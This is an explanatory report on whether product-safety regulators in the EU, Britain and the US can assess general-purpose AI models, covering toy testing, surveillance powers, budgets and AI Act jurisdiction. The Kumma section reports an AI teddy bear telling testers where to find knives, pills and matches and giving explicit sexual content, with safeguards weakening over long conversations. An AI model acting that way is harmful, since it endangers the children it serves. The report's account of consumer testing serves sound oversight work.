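# The technical capacity of product-safety regulators to assess general-purpose AI models

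## What product-safety regulators do and what a general-purpose model is

Product-safety regulators are public bodies that check whether goods on sale meet legal safety requirements and can order dangerous ones off the market. European Union law calls them market surveillance authorities. Every member state must have at least one, and together they oversee toys, machinery, radio equipment and a large share of other manufactured goods. Britain and the United States have agencies that do much the same job.

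A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. Such models have begun to fall within the remit of product-safety regulators. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on market surveillance authorities to police AI products. In Germany, the bodies that already inspect machinery and medical devices will take on the Act's tasks for those products unless lawmakers decide otherwise, according to *Market surveillance*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Whether authorities like these can assess a risk in the model itself, rather than in the product around it, depends a good deal on how they work now.

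### An ordinary check, from shop to recall

Before a product goes on sale, someone has to establish that it meets the legal requirements. This is called conformity assessment, and for toys the maker usually does it, before any regulator sees the product. According to an industry bulletin by Cristal Standards, the EU's new toy regulation requires the maker to carry out a safety assessment and then either apply harmonised standards or go through an "EU-type examination", in which an outside testing organisation, called a notified body, examines a specimen of the toy. The AI Act also uses notified bodies. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a national authority designates each body and notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the body must be independent of the company whose product it assesses.

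A harmonised standard is a European technical standard with legal effect. Under Article 15 of the toy regulation, reproduced in Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*, a toy that meets the standard is presumed to meet the safety requirements the standard covers. (The new regulation applies only from August 2030, as Eurofins' *Tech Watch* notes, but the directive it replaces works the same way.) The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, keeps the technical file for ten years and puts the CE marking on the toy. The European Parliament's *Toy safety* correctly describes that marking as a sign of conformity with EU safety standards, but on many toys it rests on the maker's own assessment, and no official has tested the toy at that point.

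Market surveillance is the checking that authorities do on products already on the market. In 2024, fourteen authorities sent 89 swings, indoor climbing frames and activity towers to a laboratory for testing. According to the European Commission's *Toys (Indoor climbing toys, Swings and Activity towers)*, 74 of them failed at least one test. The authorities chose the samples and may well have picked products they expected to fail, so the 83% failure rate is not an estimate for the whole market. It does suggest that an unchecked declaration of conformity is weak evidence of compliance.

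One example of a product-safety check involves neocubes, which are sets of small, strong magnetic balls that people stack into shapes. The European Commission's *Toys with magnets* describes how, in 2022, thirteen authorities from twelve countries collected 145 magnetic toys from shops and websites, including fifteen novelty toys of this kind. Sellers often label neocubes for ages 14 and up, or avoid calling them toys at all. An expert group of national authorities had decided that they are still toys, and subject to toy law, because younger children will foreseeably play with them.

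The authorities sent everything to one laboratory, which tested the samples against EN 71-1, the harmonised standard for the mechanical and physical properties of toys. The standard has a clause on magnets because two magnets in a child's gut can pull together through the intestinal wall and perforate it. Any magnet that can come loose has to satisfy one of two conditions:

- its magnetic flux index is below 50 kG²mm² (square the field strength at the magnet's surface, in kilogauss, and multiply by the area of the pole in square millimetres), or
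- it is too big to fit inside a small cylinder that stands in for a young child's throat.

A manufacturer that wants to use a stronger magnet can encase it to make it bigger. Belgium's economy ministry, FPS Economy, advises manufacturers that the casing must then withstand twisting, pulling, dropping and crushing.

Twelve of the fifteen novelty toys failed the magnet clause. The laboratory also found a gap in the standard, which requires testing only one ball per set. Balls from the same set gave considerably different readings, and in some cases the result depended on the colour and thickness of a magnetic paint.

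When a toy fails a test, the authority has to work out how dangerous the failure is before it can take the toy off the shelf. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs most of this work, defines risk as the probability that a hazard causes harm, combined with the severity of that harm. A risk is "serious" if the combination calls for rapid intervention. The maker or importer, whichever the case is against, then gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The decision has to state its exact grounds and explain how the company can challenge it.

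After that the authority can require corrective action, such as a withdrawal, which stops a product in the supply chain, or a recall, which gets it back from people who already own it. The magnet campaign led to five recalls, six withdrawals, three bans and three stops on sales. When the risk is serious, the authority also sends an alert through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system, so that other countries can act. In a typical alert from May 2026, Hungary reported a soft toy whose eyes come off easily and could choke a small child, and the toy was recalled from end users (STC, 2026).

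This process is slow. The authorities opened the tender for a laboratory in May 2022, and the laboratory finished testing in late November. By mid-April 2023 four alerts had gone out and eight were still pending.

### The powers behind the check

Authorities need only a few of their powers to deal with magnetic balls. Regulation 2019/1020 lists the minimum powers that every member state must give them. An authority can demand documents, technical specifications and data about a product, wherever the company stores them, including access to embedded software as far as it needs this to judge whether the product complies. It can inspect premises unannounced, open investigations on its own initiative and impose penalties. It can also acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, which means taking them apart to find out how they work. According to the preamble, cover purchases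 are for cases where the authority cannot get the evidence any other way.

If nothing else will eliminate a serious risk, the authority can also require a website to remove content about the product or display a warning. If the website does not comply, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to it. The authority must use all of these powers proportionately, and a member state may require it to go to court before using them.

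Under the European Union's regulation, the Commission can designate a public laboratory, or one of its own, as a Union testing facility, including for products where testing capacity is missing. Member states must give their authorities enough competent staff and money, but the legislators admitted in the preamble that resources differ and that enforcement is stricter in some countries than in others.

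Some of this may change soon. The Commission has been reviewing the regulation as part of a package that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the "European product act". In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported on a draft law on illegal imports that would add a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement.

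### What a general-purpose model is

A talking teddy bear might use a general-purpose model. A microphone picks up what the child says, the bear's software sends the words over the internet, and the model, running on a company's servers, writes the reply.

The bear is a product in the traditional sense. Its conversation software is an AI system, which Marcelin defines as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and generates outputs from the inputs it receives. The AI system is the finished application, and the model is one component of it. The model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training on text and other data, and the code that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. Marcelin gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of models. The model that answers the child may also be drafting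 contracts and writing software for other customers at the same moment.

The bear can therefore be dangerous in several ways. Its eyes may come off, which is a hazard covered by EN 71-1. The toy company may have set up the conversation badly, for example by leaving out a filter for adult subjects, which is a fault in the AI system. The danger may also come from what the model itself can do or tends to do, whichever product it is in, and this is called a model-level risk. If a model readily encourages a distressed person to hurt themselves, a bear, a homework helper and a customer-service chatbot that use it may all do the same, and fixing the bear would not fix the other two.

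The AI Act has a further category for the most capable general-purpose models, called systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm specific to such models. Marcelin mentions negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security. A model falls into the category if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the European Commission designates it. Its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) then has extra duties, including model evaluation, which is structured testing of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. An evaluator might give the model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or ask it in many different wordings for instructions that it should refuse to give. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities supervise AI systems, while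 the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the models.

### Why a model is harder to test than a toy

**The model usually runs on the provider's computers.** An inspector who buys a talking toy bear under a cover identity therefore gets the toy's hardware and some software, but not the model. Reverse-engineering the bear will show where it sends the child's words, but very little about what happens to them there. The inspector can also talk to the bear, but only as a customer would, through whatever filters the toy company and the provider have added.

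The provider can also change the model, or the instructions and filters around it, without telling anyone. The neocubes stored in the laboratory were the same in April as in November, but a bear that passed in November might be running on a different model by April. The test report would then describe a model the bear no longer uses. Regulators already face a milder version of this problem with software updates to connected products, but there the authority can at least keep an old unit.

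Open-weight models do not have this problem. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and keep an unchanging copy for as long as a case lasts. A second laboratory can repeat the test on the same file. Enforcement may be harder, however, because a recall cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied. Users can also train their copies further, so the version in a given product may not behave like the one the laboratory tested.

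**Its uses are open-ended.** Under Regulation 2019/1020, an authority judges a product by its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. This is manageable for toys, though some uses are surprising. Older children were using magnetic balls as fake piercings, a misuse that had spread on social media. In the 2024 campaign, some swings had interchangeable seats that put them in two age categories at once, and a climbing arch turned upside down could count as a seesaw, which the toy standards did not cover. A general-purpose model is much harder to assess because it will attempt nearly any task a user can put into words. Nobody can list all its foreseeable uses, so the evaluator has to choose which abilities and harms to look for, and a clean result covers only those.

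**Its outputs vary from run to run.** A language model typically writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer one day and a harmful one the next, even if nothing has changed. This makes a single test nearly worthless, and a few dozen may not be much better. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain question once in a thousand tries. A laboratory that asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.905). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the laboratory would have to ask about 3,000 times. These figures cover only one wording of one question, and a slight rephrasing may have quite a different failure rate. Magnetic balls also vary, as the laboratory found, but measuring more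 balls from the box solves that problem.

**There is no settled standard for what counts as a pass for a general-purpose model.** For a loose magnet small enough to swallow, the limit is 50 kG²mm², and laboratories in Malta and Norway will apply the same figure. No comparable limit exists for how often a model may give dangerous advice or how much it may help with a cyberattack. Standards bodies could write such limits, but they are slow. The Commission's reform proposals of October 2026 would, by its own estimate, cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Even four years is a long time in a field where providers replace their leading models within months.

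### What an assessor needs

The thirteen authorities that tested magnetic toys needed five things and got them all fairly easily. They had jurisdiction once the expert group had decided that neocubes are toys. Their staff could do the job, with a checklist from a technical expert to help them with warnings and markings. They could buy the product in a shop. They could hire outside laboratories that had the tools, and ten of the 93 that the project team approached made an offer. They could also defend their findings against a maker's objections, because the limit was in a published standard and another laboratory could measure the same ball again.

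Anyone assessing a general-purpose model needs five things: jurisdiction, staff, access, tools and a finding that will stand up in court. They are best considered in that order, because an authority needs the right to open a case before specialists are much use to it, and those specialists need access to the model before they can make much use of good tests.

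## What product-safety authorities can test today

The EU has around 1,000 market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2025). Most are offices inside a larger ministry or inspectorate, and each is responsible for certain products, so a country's toy inspectors and its radio inspectors may answer to different ministers. This makes their combined capacity hard to assess. The Commission has planned an evaluation of the current rules for the last quarter of 2026, which is later than the date it set for proposing their replacement (Ashton, *European product act*, 2026). For now, the evidence on the authorities' capacity comes from narrower studies and from counts of the checks they carry out.

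### Budgets and staff

In *Mapping the funding gaps in the market surveillance and customs enforcement*, D'Angelo, Casolari and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how countries pay for this work. They counted 178 authorities in Italy, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, and found no public totals for their funding. When they wrote to the authorities to ask, only a small minority replied.

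The replies suggest that budgets are based more on past funding than on need. An authority tends to get roughly what it got the year before, plus some extra when lawmakers give it a new task. Spain's authority for telecommunications equipment receives €524,000 a year, mainly to pay for outside testing and technical assistance. This kind of authority would probably check the Bluetooth link in a talking toy.

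The EU adds €105 million for 2021 to 2027, which is about €15 million a year, or €15,000 per authority if split equally. In practice, the money pays for shared resources such as joint testing campaigns, databases and the Union testing facilities. D'Angelo and colleagues cite the Commission's own interim evaluation, which found that this support does not make up for staff shortages and rigid budgets at national level.

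Nobody can say very precisely how large the shortfall is. Calculating it would require knowing how many inspections an authority should carry out, and no EU document sets a minimum. The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of the application of the market surveillance provisions* (2017) found no correlation between authorities' budgets from 2011 to 2013 and the number of businesses in the sectors they supervised, which suggests a mismatch between funding and workload.

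The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, adopted its own *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* in April 2026. According to Ashton, it found overall that the problems lie in enforcement and not in the rules. Its recommendations include adequate and predictable staff and funding, with measurable indicators of how well countries apply the rules. The committee also wants future revisions to address the specific characteristics of AI and other digital technologies.

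With more money, an authority could buy new instruments more easily than it could hire people who know how to use them. D'Angelo and colleagues note that salaries and training take up most of an authority's spending and are slow to change, whereas a one-off investment in laboratory equipment or data tools can improve its work fairly soon.

### How much they check

The number of checks is better documented than the budgets. The figures below come from Ashton and the European Commission's *The 2026 Annual Single Market and Competitiveness Report* (2026).

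| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product investigations per million inhabitants (median member state) | – | 82 | 102 |
| Customs checks on product compliance per million imports | 203 | 124 | 82 |
| Parcels worth up to €150 entering the EU (billions) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

At the 2024 rate, a country of ten million people would carry out about 1,000 investigations a year across toys, machinery, electronics and everything else its authorities supervise. The Commission calls the performance of market surveillance "still insufficient". The rise from 82 to 102 investigations per million people may also be partly due to better reporting. According to the Commission's Single Market and Competitiveness Scoreboard, some countries probably under-reported their investigations in the first years of compulsory data collection.

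Customs officers checked about one import in 4,900 for product compliance in 2022, but only about one in 12,000 in 2024. Ashton attributes the drop to the growing number of shipments, which reached an estimated 5.8 billion in 2025.

The rate of non-compliance that inspectors find depends heavily on which products they check and how. Authorities that answered a survey for the Commission's 2025 report found non-compliant products in about 10% of their checks (11% in 2019 and 9% in 2022). Laboratory campaigns produce much higher figures. Between April and June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. According to Ashton, 55% broke some rule, and laboratory testing found 84% to be dangerous. In October 2026 the Commission announced that 82% of the 83 safety shoe models in another campaign had failed on performance,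 paperwork or both (*Safety shoes failing EU rules spark recalls, bans, and fines*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The gap probably arises partly because campaigns target suspect products, as with the swings and climbing frames, and partly because laboratory tests can find faults that checking the label cannot.

The shoe campaign is also a fair example of what these authorities do well. The most common faults were weak anti-static properties and poor resistance to impact and punctures. A laboratory can measure each of these with a machine and compare the result with a published limit, as it can with the pull of a magnet.

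### Checks that never touch the product

Much of the authorities' newer work is done online. They use a web crawler, a program that searches shopping sites for products that already have a Safety Gate alert. In 2025 it checked more than 1.6 million websites and found over 20,800 such products (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). The crawler saves a great deal of manual searching, but it can only find products that someone has already examined and reported.

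In the best-known exercise of this sort, the product safety sweep, authorities across the EU check online listings at the same time. The 2026 sweep covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). Officials checked whether each listing identified the product, its manufacturer and a responsible person in the EU. Only 58% identified all three. The authorities then sent the marketplaces 560 orders about listings that fell short.

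The sweep checked the information in product listings but not the safety of the products, so it could miss a cot that traps a baby's head and flag a safe one because its listing had no address.

The first sweep, in 2025, worked much the same way. Authorities examined 1,741 listings for baby products and sent 252 takedown orders, 72 of them from Ireland, according to *EU and Irish consumer authorities order the removal of 252 baby product listings*, published by Ireland's consumer protection regulator, the CCPC. Some orders concerned products that authorities had already recalled. Ashton notes that in six cases a product reappeared after a very large platform had removed it.

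Even the information on a listing takes work to verify. In the second half of 2023, authorities from eleven countries took 215 online offers from sellers outside the EU and asked each seller who was responsible for the product inside it. According to the Commission's 2025 report, 43% named someone. The authorities then wrote to the people and companies named, and only about a third confirmed that they were responsible. This left 31 of the 215 offers, or 14%, that met the requirement. If an authority cannot find anyone in the EU who is responsible for a toy, it will struggle to find out which AI model the toy uses.

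### Britain and the United States

Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards, part of the Department for Business and Trade, leads on national cases, while local trading standards officers do much of the checking in shops and warehouses. In 2024 the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, the officers' professional body, estimated that these local services had lost between 30% and 50% of their staff over the previous decade.

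The national office has some experience with software. Since April 2024 it has enforced security rules for connected consumer products, which forbid easily guessed default passwords and require makers to state how long they will supply security updates. In 2022 it published a study of AI and product safety by a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services. The consultants thought the existing framework could cope with many of the AI products then on sale. They were less sure it could handle software that changes after the sale or harm that is not physical.

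The US Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees more than 15,000 kinds of product on a budget of about $151 million (2024) and has its own testing laboratory in Maryland. President Trump removed three of its five commissioners in May 2025, and by the end of August only one was left. That year the administration also proposed moving the agency's work into the health department.

In a 2021 report on AI in consumer products, the American agency's staff suggested that an assessor first establish whether a product contains AI, then work out what the AI does, whether it could contribute to an injury, and whether its behaviour might change over time. These questions are sensible, but they are not a test that a laboratory could run. The agency also interprets its remit narrowly. In 2018, when it asked for comments on connected products, it said that it did not regard data security and privacy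 as hazards for it to address.

### My Friend Cayla

My Friend Cayla, a doll made by Genesis Toys, was one of the first talking toys to face serious action from a regulator. The doll had a microphone, a speaker and a Bluetooth link to an app on a parent's phone. When a child asked a question, the app sent the recording over the internet to speech-recognition software, which turned it into text. The app then found an answer in prepared material or on the web.

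The Norwegian Consumer Council, a publicly funded body, examined the Cayla doll in 2016 with help from the technology consultancy Bouvet. In the main test, they successfully connected a phone that had nothing to do with the doll's owner. The connection required no password, and nobody had to press a button on the doll. A stranger within Bluetooth range, perhaps on the other side of a wall, could listen to the child through the microphone and talk back through the speaker. The council published its findings that December under the title *#Toyfail*.

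Stefan Hessel, a law student at Saarland University in Germany, argued that the Cayla doll was an illegal surveillance device and took the matter to the Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator banned the doll in February 2017, about ten weeks after the Norwegian report. Retailers stopped selling it. The regulator told parents who had already bought the doll to destroy it, but said it did not plan to take action against them.

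The ban rested on an unusual provision of German telecommunications law, which made it an offence even to own a transmitter disguised as an everyday object and suited to secret listening. The regulator therefore needed to show only that the doll concealed a microphone and could transmit sound without anyone noticing. What Cayla said to children did not matter to the case. The doll also had no general-purpose model to examine, because its answers came from a script or a search.

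A product-safety body dealt quickly with a fault in a talking toy, but the fault was in a radio link, which a telecoms regulator understands well. Outsiders had found the fault and pointed out which law applied.

### Security rules for connected products

A regulator would no longer need an espionage law to act against a doll like Cayla. Since August 2025, EU law has required internet-connected radio equipment, including most Wi-Fi or Bluetooth products that can go online, to have protections against harm to networks. Connected toys must also protect personal data and privacy, and products that handle payments must guard against fraud.

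The matching harmonised standard, EN 18031, shows how product-safety testing can extend to software. The assessor begins by listing what needs protection, such as the sound from a microphone, and every route by which someone could reach it. The assessment then has three parts:

- reading the maker's documents to see whether the planned protection suits each route,
- examining the product for routes that the maker left out, and
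- attacking the protection to see whether it holds.

Cayla would have failed the first part because its Bluetooth link had no protection to describe. The Commission also attached conditions when it gave the standard legal effect. For example, a product that lets its user continue without setting a password gets no presumption of conformity on that point, even if it follows the standard.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of 2024, goes further and covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Makers will have to keep a list of each product's software components and fix security holes throughout a support period. Talking toys with an internet connection fall into a stricter class, whose makers must use an outside assessor unless they fully apply a suitable standard. Most of the duties start in December 2027, but the reporting duties took effect on 11 September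 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a security hole in its product must now send national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

Authorities that enforce these laws will have to read software documentation, follow how data moves through a product and judge whether an attack succeeded. These skills would also be useful for assessing AI products. However, ANEC (2026), which represents consumers in European standard-setting, finds that many market surveillance authorities lack the expertise, tools and training to deal with cybersecurity and AI-related safety.

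Security skills carry over only partly to assessing AI models. A security test checks whether someone can gain access without permission, so a toy with an encrypted connection and a strong password may pass and still tell a child something dangerous.

### Kumma

This is roughly what happened with Kumma, a $99 teddy bear sold by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. It looked much like any other teddy bear, but its replies came from a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

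The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found the problem while testing several AI toys marketed for young children. The tests were for the 2025 edition of *Trouble in Toyland*, the survey of dangerous toys that the group has published annually for about four decades. The testers talked to the toys as a child might, and also asked directly about subjects that a toy should avoid, such as where to find dangerous household objects. Some conversations were short, and others lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

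Kumma did worst. It told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and explained how to strike a match. When a tester brought up sex, the bear described bondage and role-play in explicit detail and introduced new sexual topics. The testers also noticed that the toys' safeguards tended to weaken as a conversation went on. A laboratory that asked each question once, in a fresh conversation, could easily have missed this.

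PIRG published the results in November 2025. Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models for violating its policies, and FoloToy took its products off sale and announced a safety audit. FoloToy resumed selling Kumma before the end of the month.

This was much faster than the magnet campaign, which took most of a year to get from tender to first alerts. But the companies took the bear off sale under pressure from bad publicity, without a regulator using its powers, and they also decided when it was safe to bring it back. In a recall, an authority could have demanded evidence that the fault was gone.

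PIRG's test showed that the bear was unsuitable for children, but it could not show why. GPT-4o may have been too willing to discuss such things with anyone who kept talking, or FoloToy may have given it poor instructions and left out a filter. To find out which, an assessor would have to put the same conversations to the model directly, many times, first without FoloToy's instructions and then with them, and also try other products that used the same model. Bad replies in all these tests would point to the model, while bad replies only with FoloToy's instructions would make the bear's set-up the more likely cause. An outsider could pay OpenAI for direct access and test the model without FoloToy's instructions, but only FoloToy could supply the instructions and filters needed for the rest.

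PIRG tested the finished toy and did not attempt such a comparison. The official 2026 campaigns on childcare products, gym equipment and safety shoes did not require one. An authority that took up a case like Kumma could use its existing powers to demand FoloToy's instructions and filters, and could hire a laboratory to repeat PIRG's conversations. It would have to turn to OpenAI, which did not make the bear, to assess the model itself.

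## Which authority may investigate a model

Under the AI Act, different authorities supervise FoloToy, which makes the Kumma teddy bear, and OpenAI, which makes the bear's underlying model, GPT-4o. The inspectors who can take the bear off the market cannot fine OpenAI for a fault in GPT-4o, because the AI Office is responsible for models.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), usually known as the Omnibus, changed some of the details by amending the AI Act. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers over models began on 2 August.

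### Who supervises what

Article 74 of the AI Act extends the market surveillance rules in Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems. National authorities can therefore use their existing powers, such as demanding documents and ordering recalls, against a company whose AI system breaks the Act. If the system is part of a toy and counts as high-risk, a legal category with stricter requirements, the authority that already inspects toys is responsible for it by default.

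Articles 88 to 94 deal with models. Under Article 88, only the Commission may enforce the duties of model providers, and it delegates the work to the AI Office. Under the later articles, the AI Office can monitor providers, take complaints from companies that build on a model, receive warnings from a panel of scientists, demand documents, evaluate the model and require corrective measures. The Commission's exclusive power covers only enforcement, so these articles do not stop a toy inspector from questioning a model and using the answers as evidence about a toy.

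The AI Office can enforce only the duties that providers have, which do not include a general duty to make a model safe. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address the dangers those models pose. The Commission's examples include chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control.

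A model that tells a small child where to find matches does not fit easily under any of these headings. The AI Office could therefore have jurisdiction over GPT-4o but no rule that covers most of what PIRG found. A toy authority probably has such a rule but can apply it only to the bear.

Many AI systems come from the company that made the underlying model, as ChatGPT does. Article 75 of the original Act gave the AI Office powers over these systems. The Omnibus makes its competence exclusive and extends it to companies in the same group, so a provider cannot change its supervisor by moving an app into a subsidiary. It also adds systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, which are services that the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act because of their size. The division now looks like this:

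| Subject of the investigation | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| An AI system by the provider of its own model | AI Office, with exceptions that include toys |
| An AI system inside a very large platform or search engine | AI Office, whoever made the model |
| Most other AI systems | National authorities |

The exceptions in the second row leave national authorities in charge of any system related to the products in the Act's Annex I, which include toys, lifts and medical devices. National authorities also remain in charge of certain systems in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts. The Commission's August announcement omits these exceptions, so a toy inspector who relied on it could wrongly refer a case to the Commission.

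A chatbot inside a large social network falls under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and the Commission enforces both laws against the largest services. But according to the preamble of the Omnibus, officials may use information from an inquiry under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

### When an investigation runs into the model

An authority can often show that a toy is unsafe without examining the model. It needs to know more to establish whether the toy company is at fault or whether a proposed fix will work.

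Article 75(3) applies when a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model. Once the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then enforces access and has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. The Omnibus did not change this procedure.

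The authority gets information this way, but the AI Office does not have to test the model for it. The AI Office also decides what is relevant, although it may know very little about toys. The bigger obstacle is that the procedure applies only to high-risk systems, and a talking bear may not be one. The AI in a toy is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

- it is a safety component of the toy, or is itself the toy, and
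- toy law requires an outside body to assess the toy before sale.

Under the Omnibus, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if the product uses it solely for convenience, user assistance or similar purposes. A company that makes a talking toy bear could argue that the bear's conversation is entertainment and so falls under the exclusion. An inspector could reply that a bear that tells a four-year-old where to find knives has failed in a way that endangers the child.

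The second condition is no easier to settle. A toy maker can skip outside assessment only by applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The EN 71 standards have no test for what a toy says, so talking toys could need outside assessment. But the legislators wrote in the preamble that a product does not need an outside assessor just because it contains high-risk AI.

An authority probably cannot use Article 75(3) for a toy before August 2028, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, including the one that classifies a toy as high-risk. The rules for AI in Annex I products such as toys now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Those for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Legislators postponed the rules partly because standards were late and national authorities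 were set up late.

Until then, the authority has a weaker option under Article 88(2). It may ask the Commission to use its powers over models where this is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own tasks under the AI Act. The request need not concern a high-risk system, but the article sets no deadline for a reply. Checking whether a toy bear complies with toy law is also not a task under the AI Act, so the authority would have to suspect a breach of an AI Act rule that already applies, such as the ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities in harmful ways or the duty since August 2026 to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

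A machinery inspector who wants to know why a factory robot's language model misread an instruction may have no formal route to the AI Office. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including Article 75, does not apply to high-risk systems. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that those requirements must reflect, but the list leaves out the procedure for getting information about a model.

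### One toy with three possible models

If a talking toy gives a child dangerous advice, the national toy authority always tests the toy, but its chances of finding the cause depend a good deal on where the model came from.

If the toy company built on another company's model, as FoloToy did, only the AI Office can require the model's provider to undergo an evaluation. The toy authority can pay for ordinary access and test the model with its own questions. The case is most likely to stall when the authority asks the toy company how the model works and the company does not know. Model providers must give their customers some documentation, but not a full account of the model's training and testing. The authority could then turn to the AI Office, which might find that the provider has not breached any duty.

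Enforcement starts even later for older models. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4o, into compliance with the Act. If an authority found an unsafe toy bear running on GPT-4o today, it could recall the bear, but it would be another eight months before the AI Office could enforce the Act against OpenAI for that model.

If the model's provider also makes the toy, the national authority still tests the toy because of the exception for Annex I products. The AI Office may test the model. The authority should find it easier to get information in this case, because it can demand documents from the provider as the toy's maker. The provider may object that some of the documents concern the model and that only the AI Office may request them.

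The two supervisors could also reach different conclusions about nearly the same software. Suppose the company also offers the bear's conversation software as a phone app. The national authority supervises the bear, but the AI Office has exclusive competence over the app unless the app counts as related to the toy. If the national authority suspects that the app has the same fault as the bear, it cannot open an AI Act case against the app. Under the Omnibus, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, stating the company's name, the facts and the rules it suspects the company of breaking. The AI Office must reply within four months, but only to say whether it will act or why it will not.

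The toy authority can do much more when the model is open-weight. If it has the computers and the staff, it can run the toy company's instructions on its own copy of the model and compare the answers with those of the finished toy, without anyone's permission. But only the AI Office can take enforcement action against the model's developer.

Finding a company to hold responsible for the model is likely to be difficult. The developer may have no office in the EU, and unless the model poses systemic risk, developers of open-source models do not have to appoint a representative there and are exempt from most documentation duties. The toy company may have trained the model further, but under Commission guidelines from 2025 it becomes the provider of a new model only if this takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and customising a model for a toy would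 rarely take that much.

The toy company remains responsible for its toy. If the toy counts as high-risk, the company and the model's supplier must also agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Legislators chose not to exempt open-source general-purpose models from this rule. It is hard to see how the rule will work when a toy company downloads the model from a public website and never speaks to the developer.

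### Which bodies countries have chosen

All of this assumes that each country has an authority ready to act. Member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025. Marcelin notes that in March 2026 the Commission's list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, counted nine countries in June 2026 that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that appoints outside assessors. Twelve had made only partial progress, such as a draft law or an announcement. Six had designated no authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

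The institute's overview also names the body that leads or coordinates in each country, or that the government intends to put in charge:

| Kind of lead body | Chosen | Proposed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Communications regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia | Czechia, Germany, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Digital agency or inspectorate | Denmark, Malta | Netherlands, Slovakia |
| New AI agency | Spain | Poland |
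| Government minister | Hungary, Ireland | – |
| Consumer protection body | – | France, Latvia |
| Cybersecurity agency | Italy | – |
| Data protection authority | – | Luxembourg |

The table simplifies a little. The Dutch inspectorate would share its coordinating role with the data protection authority, and Ireland planned to replace its minister with a new National AI Office by August 2026.

Communications regulators are the most common choice, in nine of the 21 countries. They know about software and networks, and some already check radio equipment, as the Bundesnetzagentur did when it banned the Cayla doll. Only France and Latvia would put a consumer protection body in charge.

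The lead body is often one of many. Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and the Dutch draft law names ten. A country's communications regulator might check whether a toy bear tells children that it is an AI, while its toy inspectors check everything else about the toy.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a much higher number than the institute's tables might suggest. The firm took its figure from the lists that member states sent to the Commission, which include existing inspectors of many kinds, such as Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The total is about twice the Commission's figure for market surveillance authorities in general, perhaps because CMS included financial and data protection regulators. Member states listed most of these bodies because of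 the products or sectors they already supervise, so the total is a poor guide to how many could handle an AI case.

With so many authorities enforcing the Act, CMS expects them to interpret it differently, at least in the first years. If one country restricts an AI system and another country or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

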